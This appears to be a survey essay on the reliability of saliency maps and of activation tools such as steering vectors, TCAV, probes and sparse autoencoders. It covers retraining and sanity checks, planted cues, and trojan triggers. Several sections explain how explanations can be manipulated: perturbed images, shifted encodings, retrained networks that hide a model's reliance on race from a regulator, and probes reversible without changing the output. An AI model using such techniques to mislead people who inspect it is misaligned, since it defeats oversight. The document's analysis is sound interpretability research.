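Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Food 101, where accuracy stayed at 83.1%. The two successful methods also use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

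Part of the failure arose because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as unimportant. When they squared the scores first, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to signed rankings, while many published maps show absolute values.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions about the new network may not hold for the original. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a watermark in the corner of the photo, and a map correctly marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn what horses look like and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. Hooker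 and colleagues reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. A good ROAR score is therefore more meaningful than a poor one.

Good ROAR scores can also be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, often improved maps' scores by processing the finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model. They traced the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry masks. This bias may have helped SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects where the other methods removed scattered pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise the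 bird-shaped hole. ROAR thus measures how much class information is left in the altered images, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network used.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid retraining by planting a cue and checking that the network relies on it before computing maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo-forest backgrounds, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. On backgrounds without animals, the network told sky from bamboo 97% of the time.

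A good map of this network would mark the background and leave the animal dark. Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods with this ideal map, and 13 had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had done best on ROAR. They then weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad the highest. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods identify the background. But the second comparison is lenient because it partly compares each method's output with its own output on the background alone.

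The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with the wrong label. The maps were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they gave little sign of the error.

In practice, people often don't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of the predictions to the class linked with it in training. To count as normal,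 a network had to keep that figure below 10%.

The maps marked a visible tag when the network relied on it. For hand X-rays, the maps' SSIM with a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.65 for the gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But for normal networks, which ignored the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, the gradient scored 0.71 when the network used the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A good method would score high when the network uses the tag and close to zero when it doesn't. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

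Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of images without the tag, since a person who doesn't know about the cue may see only such images. For hand X-rays, the SSIM between the maps of tag-reliant and normal networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that the maps give no clear warning, although scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are only a weak similarity on their own scale. The maps differed, but the scores don't show whether the tag was the reason, because any two separately trained networks may have different maps.

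Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without for each kind of cue. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. On images of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing would give 50%. So the maps contain information about the cue, often in a form that people can't see. But training the classifier took 140 networks whose status was known, which someone looking for an unknown cue would not have.

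Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the SSIM scores. Their artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, two noise images had an SSIM near zero. The constant C in the SSIM formula may explain the difference, because it pushes the score towards 1 when the variation within the maps is small. SSIM values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

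### Whether people found the faults

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a normal model, they were 4, 4 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model marked unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels or with randomised layers more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong.

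The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of them were warned about possible false cues. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a model that relied on such a cue a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. With no explanation, the median was 4. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV, the concept-based method, rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV tests a concept that the user names, so it helps only if someone already suspects the cue.

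### When the correct region is known exactly

GradCAM passed the randomisation tests of 2018, but it can highlight parts of an image that the network can't use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a version of VGG-16 with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the output. The network still ranked the right class in its top five for 87% of ImageNet photographs. They then made images with one object in the bottom 24% and another of the same class above it.

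A correct map is zero throughout the hidden part. Taimeskhanov and colleagues treated the map as a vector and measured the error as the length of its hidden part divided by the length of the whole. GradCAM's error averaged 22.7%, while a uniformly bright map would score 49%, the square root of 0.24. GradCAM therefore favours the visible part, but far from perfectly. The error arises because GradCAM's single weight per grid also applies to cells that the later layers ignore. HiResCAM, which weights each cell separately, scored exactly zero.

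Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on networks with a planted trojan, a small trigger that changes the network's prediction when it appears in an image. They measured the average absolute difference per pixel between each method's map and the true outline of the trigger. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, consistently beat a blank map.

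A map can score worse than a blank map and still show clearly where the trigger is. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that gives the trigger a perfect score of 1 and everything else 0.1 has an error of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, although the trigger would be easy to see on it. A map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would beat the blank map. The result therefore shows that most of the maps put too much weight outside the trigger, but not that they were useless for finding it.

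### The field's view by 2025

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) concluded in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that saliency maps provide too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes or the effects of changing an image. They also found that existing evaluations depend on implicit assumptions and don't compare the maps fairly. VarGrad's results fit this criticism, since it was among the best methods on ROAR but among the worst at matching the plain map of a planted background.

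Researchers continued to use saliency maps, but with more caution about single images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes explanation methods as essential for evaluating models, but warns that they may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the model always uses it. Some shortcuts are also present in only a fraction of the images, such as the watermark on about 20% of the horse photographs used for training in PASCAL VOC, an image dataset. Someone who inspected only a few maps could easily miss the watermark.

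## How can a saliency map change while the prediction does not?

The failures described so far mostly concern maps that stay the same when they should change. A map can also change greatly while the network's output stays the same, so it can be manipulated. Encoding the pixels differently, slightly altering the image, or altering the network can each cause this.

### Moving the zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some maps depend on how the input is encoded. The first layer of a network computes w·x + b. Add a constant vector m to every input, and replace the bias b with b − w·m. Then

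w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so the later layers receive the same numbers as before and the output is the same. The gradient is also the same, because no weight has changed. But gradient times input now multiplies the gradient by x + m instead of x.

A network with one weight, w = 3, and a bias of zero outputs 6 for the input x = 2. Gradient times input is also 3 × 2 = 6. If we add 10 to every input and set the bias to −30, the input becomes 12 and the output is still 3 × 12 − 30 = 6, but gradient times input becomes 3 × 12 = 36. Adding 10 changes only how the input is represented, like converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin.

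Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network that reached 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided-backpropagation maps were identical for the two versions, but the gradient-times-input maps differed. Gradient times input can't give a score to a pixel whose value is zero, and those pixels are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes of the digit in the second. The researchers also worked out a shift that would turn the gradient-times-input map of one digit into a drawing of a cat.

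Integrated gradients multiply by x − x′, so shifting the input doesn't change them if the baseline x′ shifts with it. An all-zero baseline failed the test because it didn't shift. A uniform black baseline passed when every pixel shifted by the same amount, but failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image. It would have passed if they had also added the checkerboard to the baseline. The map therefore depends on which baseline the user chooses to represent an absent input, and the network doesn't determine that choice.

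### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for invisibly small changes to an image that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps for each one.

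Even random noise changed which pixels ranked highest. After noise moved each pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped with the original top 1,000 by less than 30% on average. That is still far above chance, because this network's input images have about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps also stayed much the same.

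Changes designed to move the map moved it far more than noise did. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated-gradients maps were the hardest to move. None of these changes altered the predicted class, and the network's confidence stayed about the same.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tried to make the map match a target of their choice while keeping all the class probabilities nearly the same. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They tested six saliency methods on VGG-16, with 100 photographs for each, and the maps closely resembled their targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The results were similar on three other networks.

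Guided backpropagation was one of the six methods whose maps Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated by altering the image. Its map had hardly changed in the panda experiment, but there Nie and colleagues had altered the image to change the prediction, not the map. A map that barely depends on the last layers can therefore still be manipulable.

### Why curvature matters

A function of two inputs is enough to produce the effect:

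f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the point (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map assigns all the importance to x₁. If each input changes by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the map assigns all the importance to x₂.

The points where a function has the same value form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map of hills. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Someone who walks along the contour stays at the same height, and the uphill direction turns only where the contour bends. The contour of max(x₁, x₂) at height 1 has a sharp corner at (1, 1). An image gives a model many thousands of inputs, so the contour becomes a surface that can bend in many directions.

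Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let h be the gradient scaled to length one, and let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here d is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface, λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. The number β comes from replacing each ReLU with a smooth version:

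softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A large β makes the function bend sharply, and as β grows without limit the function becomes a ReLU. The bound also requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum and the nearby part of the surface to be connected.

The bound guarantees stable maps where the curvature is low, but doesn't prove that a strongly curved network has unstable maps. It is probably very loose for deep networks, because C contains products of weight sizes from many layers. It also applies only to gradient maps, although the experiments suggest something similar holds for the other methods. Two images that look alike can be far apart along the surface, so their maps may differ even when the curvature is moderate.

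Ghorbani and colleagues explain why designed changes to the input alter the saliency map so much more than noise does. For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. They work through the case S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function and w has length one. If the weights are equal in size and a designed change moves each of d inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, w·x moves by ε√d. If the signs of the moves are random, w·x typically moves by only about ε. A colour photograph with 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the designed change is nearly 400 times as effective.

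The example g(w·x) explains the size of the effect, but not how a map can shift from a truck to a cloud, because its gradient is always a multiple of w and so the ranking of the pixels never changes. The ranking can change only when a network combines several units with different weights, as in max(x₁, x₂), where a change to the input can switch a unit on or off.

### What smoothing repairs

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions, with β around 1, to compute the map, while still using the original network to make the prediction. In the example above, the gradient is then about (0.502, 0.498) at the first point and (0.498, 0.502) at the second, so the two maps are almost the same. On real photographs, this smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all six methods.

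SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, this averaging is the same as smoothing the ReLU if the noise is of a suitable kind. Smoothing the ReLU directly needs a single pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An input change can still be designed to alter a smoothed map, but both kinds of smoothing made this substantially harder.

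The smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that at low β, gradient maps resemble those of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, the methods that responded least to randomised weights in earlier tests. Smoothing may therefore make maps more stable but less sensitive to the model. Stability alone does not make a map informative, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

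### Altering the network

The experiments so far kept the network's weights fixed, apart from one bias. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that retraining a network can also make its maps misleading, even on images it was not trained on. Their altered versions of three ImageNet classifiers lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. They fooled several methods, including GradCAM, which had passed the randomisation tests of 2018. They warn that a developer could use this technique to hide a model's reliance on race from a regulator.

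Heo and colleagues also checked whether the altered network had started to use different pixels. They disturbed the pixels of each image in the order given by the original network's map, and the predictions of both networks worsened almost equally. When they followed the altered network's map instead, the predictions worsened less than with a random order. The altered network still relied on roughly the same pixels, so its map was wrong. SmoothGrad maps were harder to falsify, and producing a convincing false one lowered top-five accuracy by about 10 points.

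A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why a saliency map can change while the prediction does not. Natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network's outputs on that surface determine its derivatives along the surface, but its derivatives at right angles to the surface can take any value. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real images. The functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ give the same output for every real image, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4).

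Explanations can differ even when nobody intends to deceive. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers that measure the distance between data points in different ways, and finds that they perform similarly but have different explanations. This is weaker evidence that explanations can be manipulated, because the classifiers could still disagree about individual cases.

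### What softmax leaves open

Most classifiers turn their class scores, called logits, into probabilities with softmax:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

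If a two-class model's logits are its inputs x₁ and x₂, the probabilities depend only on the difference x₁ − x₂. Adding 7x₂ − x₁ to both logits changes them to 7x₂ and 8x₂ − x₁ but leaves their difference the same, so the prediction does not change. The gradient of the first logit, however, changes from (1, 0) to (0, 7), so the saliency map for the first class now highlights x₂ instead of x₁.

The logits' gradients can change without changing the probabilities, but only by the same amount for every class, because the differences between them are fixed. Such a change doesn't affect a map computed from the probabilities or from the difference between two logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an altered VGG19 network. Maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while maps computed from the probabilities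 didn't change.

A saliency map computed from probabilities can still change while the prediction barely does. Srinivas and Fleuret also considered adding a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the training loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope can change by εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by 10.

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of an ordinary classifier partly capture what images of each class look like, even without training to do so. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, to capture this better, its gradients became better at picking out unimportant pixels. They even picked out the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. Gradient maps may therefore look sensible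 because they reflect the images rather than because they show how the network tells one class from another.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer a simple question: how does the output change when one input feature changes a little? Their theorem covers methods with two properties. If Φⱼ is the score of feature j, the properties are

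completeness: Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

linearity: if f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then Φⱼ depends only on fⱼ and on the input and baseline values of feature j

Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows while xⱼ stays within a distance δ of its current value. The output might be flat or rising, for example. The user may apply any rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity its chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Then

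specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some values of the feature outside the interval of radius δ. It also requires the class of possible models to contain the functions that follow either behaviour near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

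The proof uses the fact that changing the function far from x can give the attribution any value. For example, with one input feature at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = 2|x − ½| both equal 1 at both points, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0 for both functions. But the first function ignores x, while the second has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so a score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

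Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. However, the image experiments tested the methods on single pixels, whereas people usually read a map for regions.

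The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient gives the correct answer to the question for small enough changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the features and run the model many times. About 20,000 runs can test whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

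### When the map is right to change

Ghorbani and colleagues offer a defence of saliency maps against their own results. A gradient map measures how the output responds to tiny changes at one input. An altered image is a different input, and if the function curves sharply between the two, its gradient changes, so the two maps can differ and both be correct. In the example of max(x₁, x₂), both gradients are exact.

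This defence fails for gradient times input when the encoding shifts, because the network responds to every image exactly as before. It also fails when a function added to the logits changes the map without changing any probability. It applies only partly to the networks that Heo and colleagues altered. The new gradients are accurate, but they mislead anyone who reads them as showing which pixels the network relies on.

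Even a correct gradient may not answer the user's question. At (1.00, 0.99), setting x₁ to zero lowers max(x₁, x₂) from 1.00 to 0.99, and setting x₂ to zero changes nothing. At (0.99, 1.00), the two inputs swap roles. The output is 1.00 at both points, and removing either input alone changes it by at most 0.01, but the gradient moves entirely from x₁ to x₂.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines predictions as robust if the predicted class stays the same for all small changes to the input, and attributions as robust if the map stays similar for the same changes. Limiting how sharply a network can respond to its input tends to make both more robust, and some training methods that make predictions robust also make attributions robust.

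A saliency map that never changes abruptly can't always be right. When a user wants to know which way to change a feature to get a different decision, the correct answer can switch suddenly near the boundary between two decisions. A method whose scores vary continuously can fail there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof of this by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the ease of manipulating saliency maps as a sign that explanations are not identifiable, meaning that the observations are compatible with more than one. It extends this concern to tools that read activations. Similar doubts arise when several steering vectors work equally well, or when small changes to a text alter which sparse-autoencoder latents are active. The diagnosis fits the choice of baseline and the freedom in the logits, where one set of predictions is compatible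 with many maps. It fits the altered photographs less well, because a fixed network has exactly one gradient at almost every image. For those photographs, it is unclear whether the gradient is what the user wanted to know.

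## Which of these failures should be expected in tools that read and edit activations?

Saliency maps score the elements of an input, while steering vectors, concept probes and sparse autoencoders work on activations. These tools may still share weaknesses with saliency maps, because the effect of a weak steering vector depends on a gradient, just as a saliency map does. We can use this link, together with the checks that researchers apply to each tool, to predict which failures should recur.

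### Steering measures a gradient along one direction

Let h be a model's activation at the layer where a user adds the steering vector v. Let s(h) be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the reply begins with a refusal. For a small strength α,

s(h + αv) − s(h) ≈ α v·∇s(h)

Here ∇s(h) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. A gradient saliency map is also a gradient of the score, but with respect to the input. The map shows every entry of its gradient, while a steering experiment measures only the component along v.

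Very different vectors can therefore have the same effect. Suppose h has two entries and the gradient is (3, −1). The vectors (1, 2) and (0, −1) both have a dot product of 1 with the gradient, so with α = 0.1 each raises the score by about 0.1, although they point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.89). In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, a user could change v in 1,599 independent directions without changing its effect on a given input. Other inputs have other gradients, though, so a vector that works on many varied inputs is less arbitrary.

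The formula also predicts the effect of a random direction. In GPT-2-XL, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.025 with the gradient, so a steering vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.25 should have about ten times the effect.

For larger α, an exact version replaces the gradient at h with its average along the path from h to h + αv:

s(h + αv) − s(h) = α v·∫₀¹ ∇s(h + tαv) dt

This is integrated gradients, with the unsteered activation as the baseline and the scores summed over all entries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses such an average to estimate how much each part of a model contributes to a steering effect. The total depends only on the two endpoints, so an experiment at one strength doesn't show what happens at other strengths.

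### How TCAV tests a concept

TCAV, the concept-based method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the same dot product. Its sensitivity score for one image is

S = ∇s(h)·v

where s is the score of a class, such as zebra, and v is the concept activation vector (CAV), scaled to length one. This is the slope of the steering effect at α = 0. The vectors can be identical too: Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe a common kind of CAV that is the difference between the mean activations of concept and non-concept examples, which is also the standard recipe for a steering vector.

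The TCAV score measures how often S is positive, not how large it is, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly in every image gets the maximum score of 1.

Because any set of images yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They typically train the CAV 500 times, each time against a new batch of random images. An irrelevant concept should raise the class score about half the time, so they use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) instead compares a concept's scores with those of control CAVs, each trained to separate one random set of images from another.

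Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer by writing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, then measured how much each relied on the image by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched that accuracy. Fifty people shown saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

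In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) later applied the significance test to colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". They expected these concepts to be irrelevant, but all of them came out significant. The t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Suppose a meaningless concept has an average score of 0.52 and single runs vary by 0.1. The average of 500 runs is then uncertain by only 0.1/√500, or about 0.004, so a trivial departure from 0.5 comes out as highly significant.

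Pfau and colleagues proposed a permutation test that shuffles the concept labels among the images and compares the real CAV with the resulting CAVs. After correction for multiple tests, none of these concepts was significant. However, nobody knows for certain that the network ignores the colour of aprons, so some of TCAV's "false positives" may be correct.

Collecting more examples makes the CAV more stable but doesn't always help. Schnoor and colleagues explain that when S is close to zero, even a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of S. The result can also depend on the layer. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), 13 of 96 sets of ImageNet scores had a consistency across layers below 0.5, while the average was 0.87.

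### When a small step misleads

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the slope at α = 0 predicts the effect of a real change. They trained a network on images of lymph nodes in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of new images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. TCAV's sensitivity scores had no detectable relation to these changes (a rank correlation of −0.09). When they instead added a CAV to the activation at a fixed strength, as steering does, and measured the change in output, the correlation was 0.85.

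A larger steering step can lower the probability of a token that a smaller step raised. Suppose a model has three possible next tokens with logits −2, 0 and 0, and steering with strength α raises them by 2α, α and 0. The second token's probability is 0.47 at α = 0, 0.58 at α = 1, 0.47 again at α = 2 and 0.27 at α = 3. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified transformer, and confirms its predictions on eleven language models.

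The choice of score matters too. In the example, the log-odds of the second token against the third rise by exactly α at every strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar linear effect on the log-odds of a concept, assuming the model represents concepts as nearly orthogonal directions.

The higher the curvature, the sooner the gradient becomes a bad guide. Curvature also explained how small changes to an image could transform its saliency map. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of a behaviour score in three language models and found that it differed between directions by factors of 50 to 3,727. The 15 most curved directions typically contained only 1 to 5% of a standard steering vector's squared length. Removing that part barely changed the vector's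 direction but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of four.

### What each check can catch

Researchers usually judge a saliency map by looking at it. Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each have a numerical check, which is a good reason to expect fewer failures from them.

Users can check a steering vector by adding it to the model's activations and observing the behaviour. A vector unrelated to what the model has learned should usually fail this check, whereas a saliency map that merely traces edges can still look convincing. But success doesn't show that the vector is the only one that works, or that the model uses this direction when nobody steers it. Unless the user also tries random directions, success doesn't show that the direction matters either, since any large enough change to the activations will change the model's output.

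Probes have to predict labels on held-out examples. A probe trained on shuffled labels can't do this better than chance, so the check rules out the failure that the shuffled-label test exposed in saliency maps. But a probe can pass even if the network has learned nothing. If a layer multiplies its input by a random square matrix, the matrix is almost certainly invertible, so a linear probe can read from the output everything it could read from the input. A probe can also pass by relying on accidental cues, because held-out examples from the same source share them. Even when the activations encode a concept, the model may not use it, so Schnoor and colleagues treat "encoded" and "used" as separate questions. Probe accuracy measures whether a concept is encoded, and TCAV tries to measure whether the model uses it.

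The check for an SAE is how well it reconstructs activations. This check can reveal a dictionary that loses too much information, but not a wrong description of a latent. It also doesn't depend on whether the network that produced the activations was trained.

### Nine predictions

These arguments lead to one prediction for each combination of tool and failure.

| Failure | Steering vectors | Concept probes | SAE features |
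|---|---|---|---|
| Model-independent | A steering vector will change the behaviour much more than a random direction of the same length. | A probe will read many concepts well above chance from a network with random weights. | SAEs trained on a random network will have auto-interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on the real one. |
| Input-insensitive | A vector built from the same prompts with shuffled trait labels will steer much less than the original. | A probe will accurately read a concept that the model doesn't use for its task. | An SAE with a fixed random dictionary will score nearly as well as one that learns its dictionary from the data. |
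| Manipulable | Vectors that point in very different directions will steer the behaviour equally well. | Someone will be able to reverse a probe's reading while the model's output stays the same. | Small edits to a text will change which latents are active while the model's output stays the same. |

Steering should therefore largely avoid the first two failures, because researchers intervene on the model and check for an effect. But shuffled labels provide a harder comparison than random directions, because the difference between two shuffled groups still lies along the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and so may affect its output more. Researchers also need to scale the vectors being compared to the same length to make the comparison fair.

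The gradient formula implies that a probe can be manipulated. Unless the probe's direction w is parallel to the gradient of the output, ∇s, some change δ to the activation has w·δ ≠ 0 and ∇s·δ = 0, so it changes the probe's reading but, to first order, not the output. Manipulating the probe may still be hard in practice, because an attacker has to find a text or a change to the model's weights that produces δ.

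### Four causes of failure

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues place saliency maps, probes and SAEs in a common statistical framework. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many locations at once. The paper's equivalent for AI is a probe that classified film reviews from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

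Méloux and colleagues distinguish four causes:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model badly, as a straight line fits a strongly curved function badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by reporting that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

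The causes need different remedies. More data reduces estimation error, but no amount of it can help researchers decide between explanations that fit equally well. Null models expose many mismatches, and testing against them can take little compute, since comparing a result with 20 random networks is enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem and trace it to two sources. Methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs, often allow too many explanations, and restricting these can help. For methods that intervene, the problem is that a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and separating them requires more varied interventions.

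One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a general theory. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies. Their framework explains why the checks on these tools leave gaps, but it doesn't predict how large the gaps will be. We can only find out by experiment whether a probe does slightly better than chance on a random network or almost as well as on a trained one.

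### The case against the analogy

Zou and colleagues make the best argument that steering vectors and probes won't repeat the history of saliency maps. They knew that history, since they cite several of the critical studies and their co-author Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski led the 2019 work on manipulating saliency maps. Been Kim likewise worked on both TCAV and the 2018 randomisation tests.

Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of evidence that a direction represents a concept. The direction should predict the concept on new data, adding it should change the model's behaviour, removing it should impair that behaviour, and restoring it after removal should bring the behaviour back. Saliency maps rarely faced tests like these. An edge detector can produce a convincing picture without using the model, but a direction that makes a model more honest must be connected to how the model works.

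Their results also suggest that the directions don't depend heavily on which examples are used. They extracted a truthfulness direction from each of three sets of questions, one with 50 examples and the others with about half a dozen each. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the three directions averaged 57%, 61% and 61% accuracy across three Llama 2 models, compared with 32% for the models' ordinary answers.

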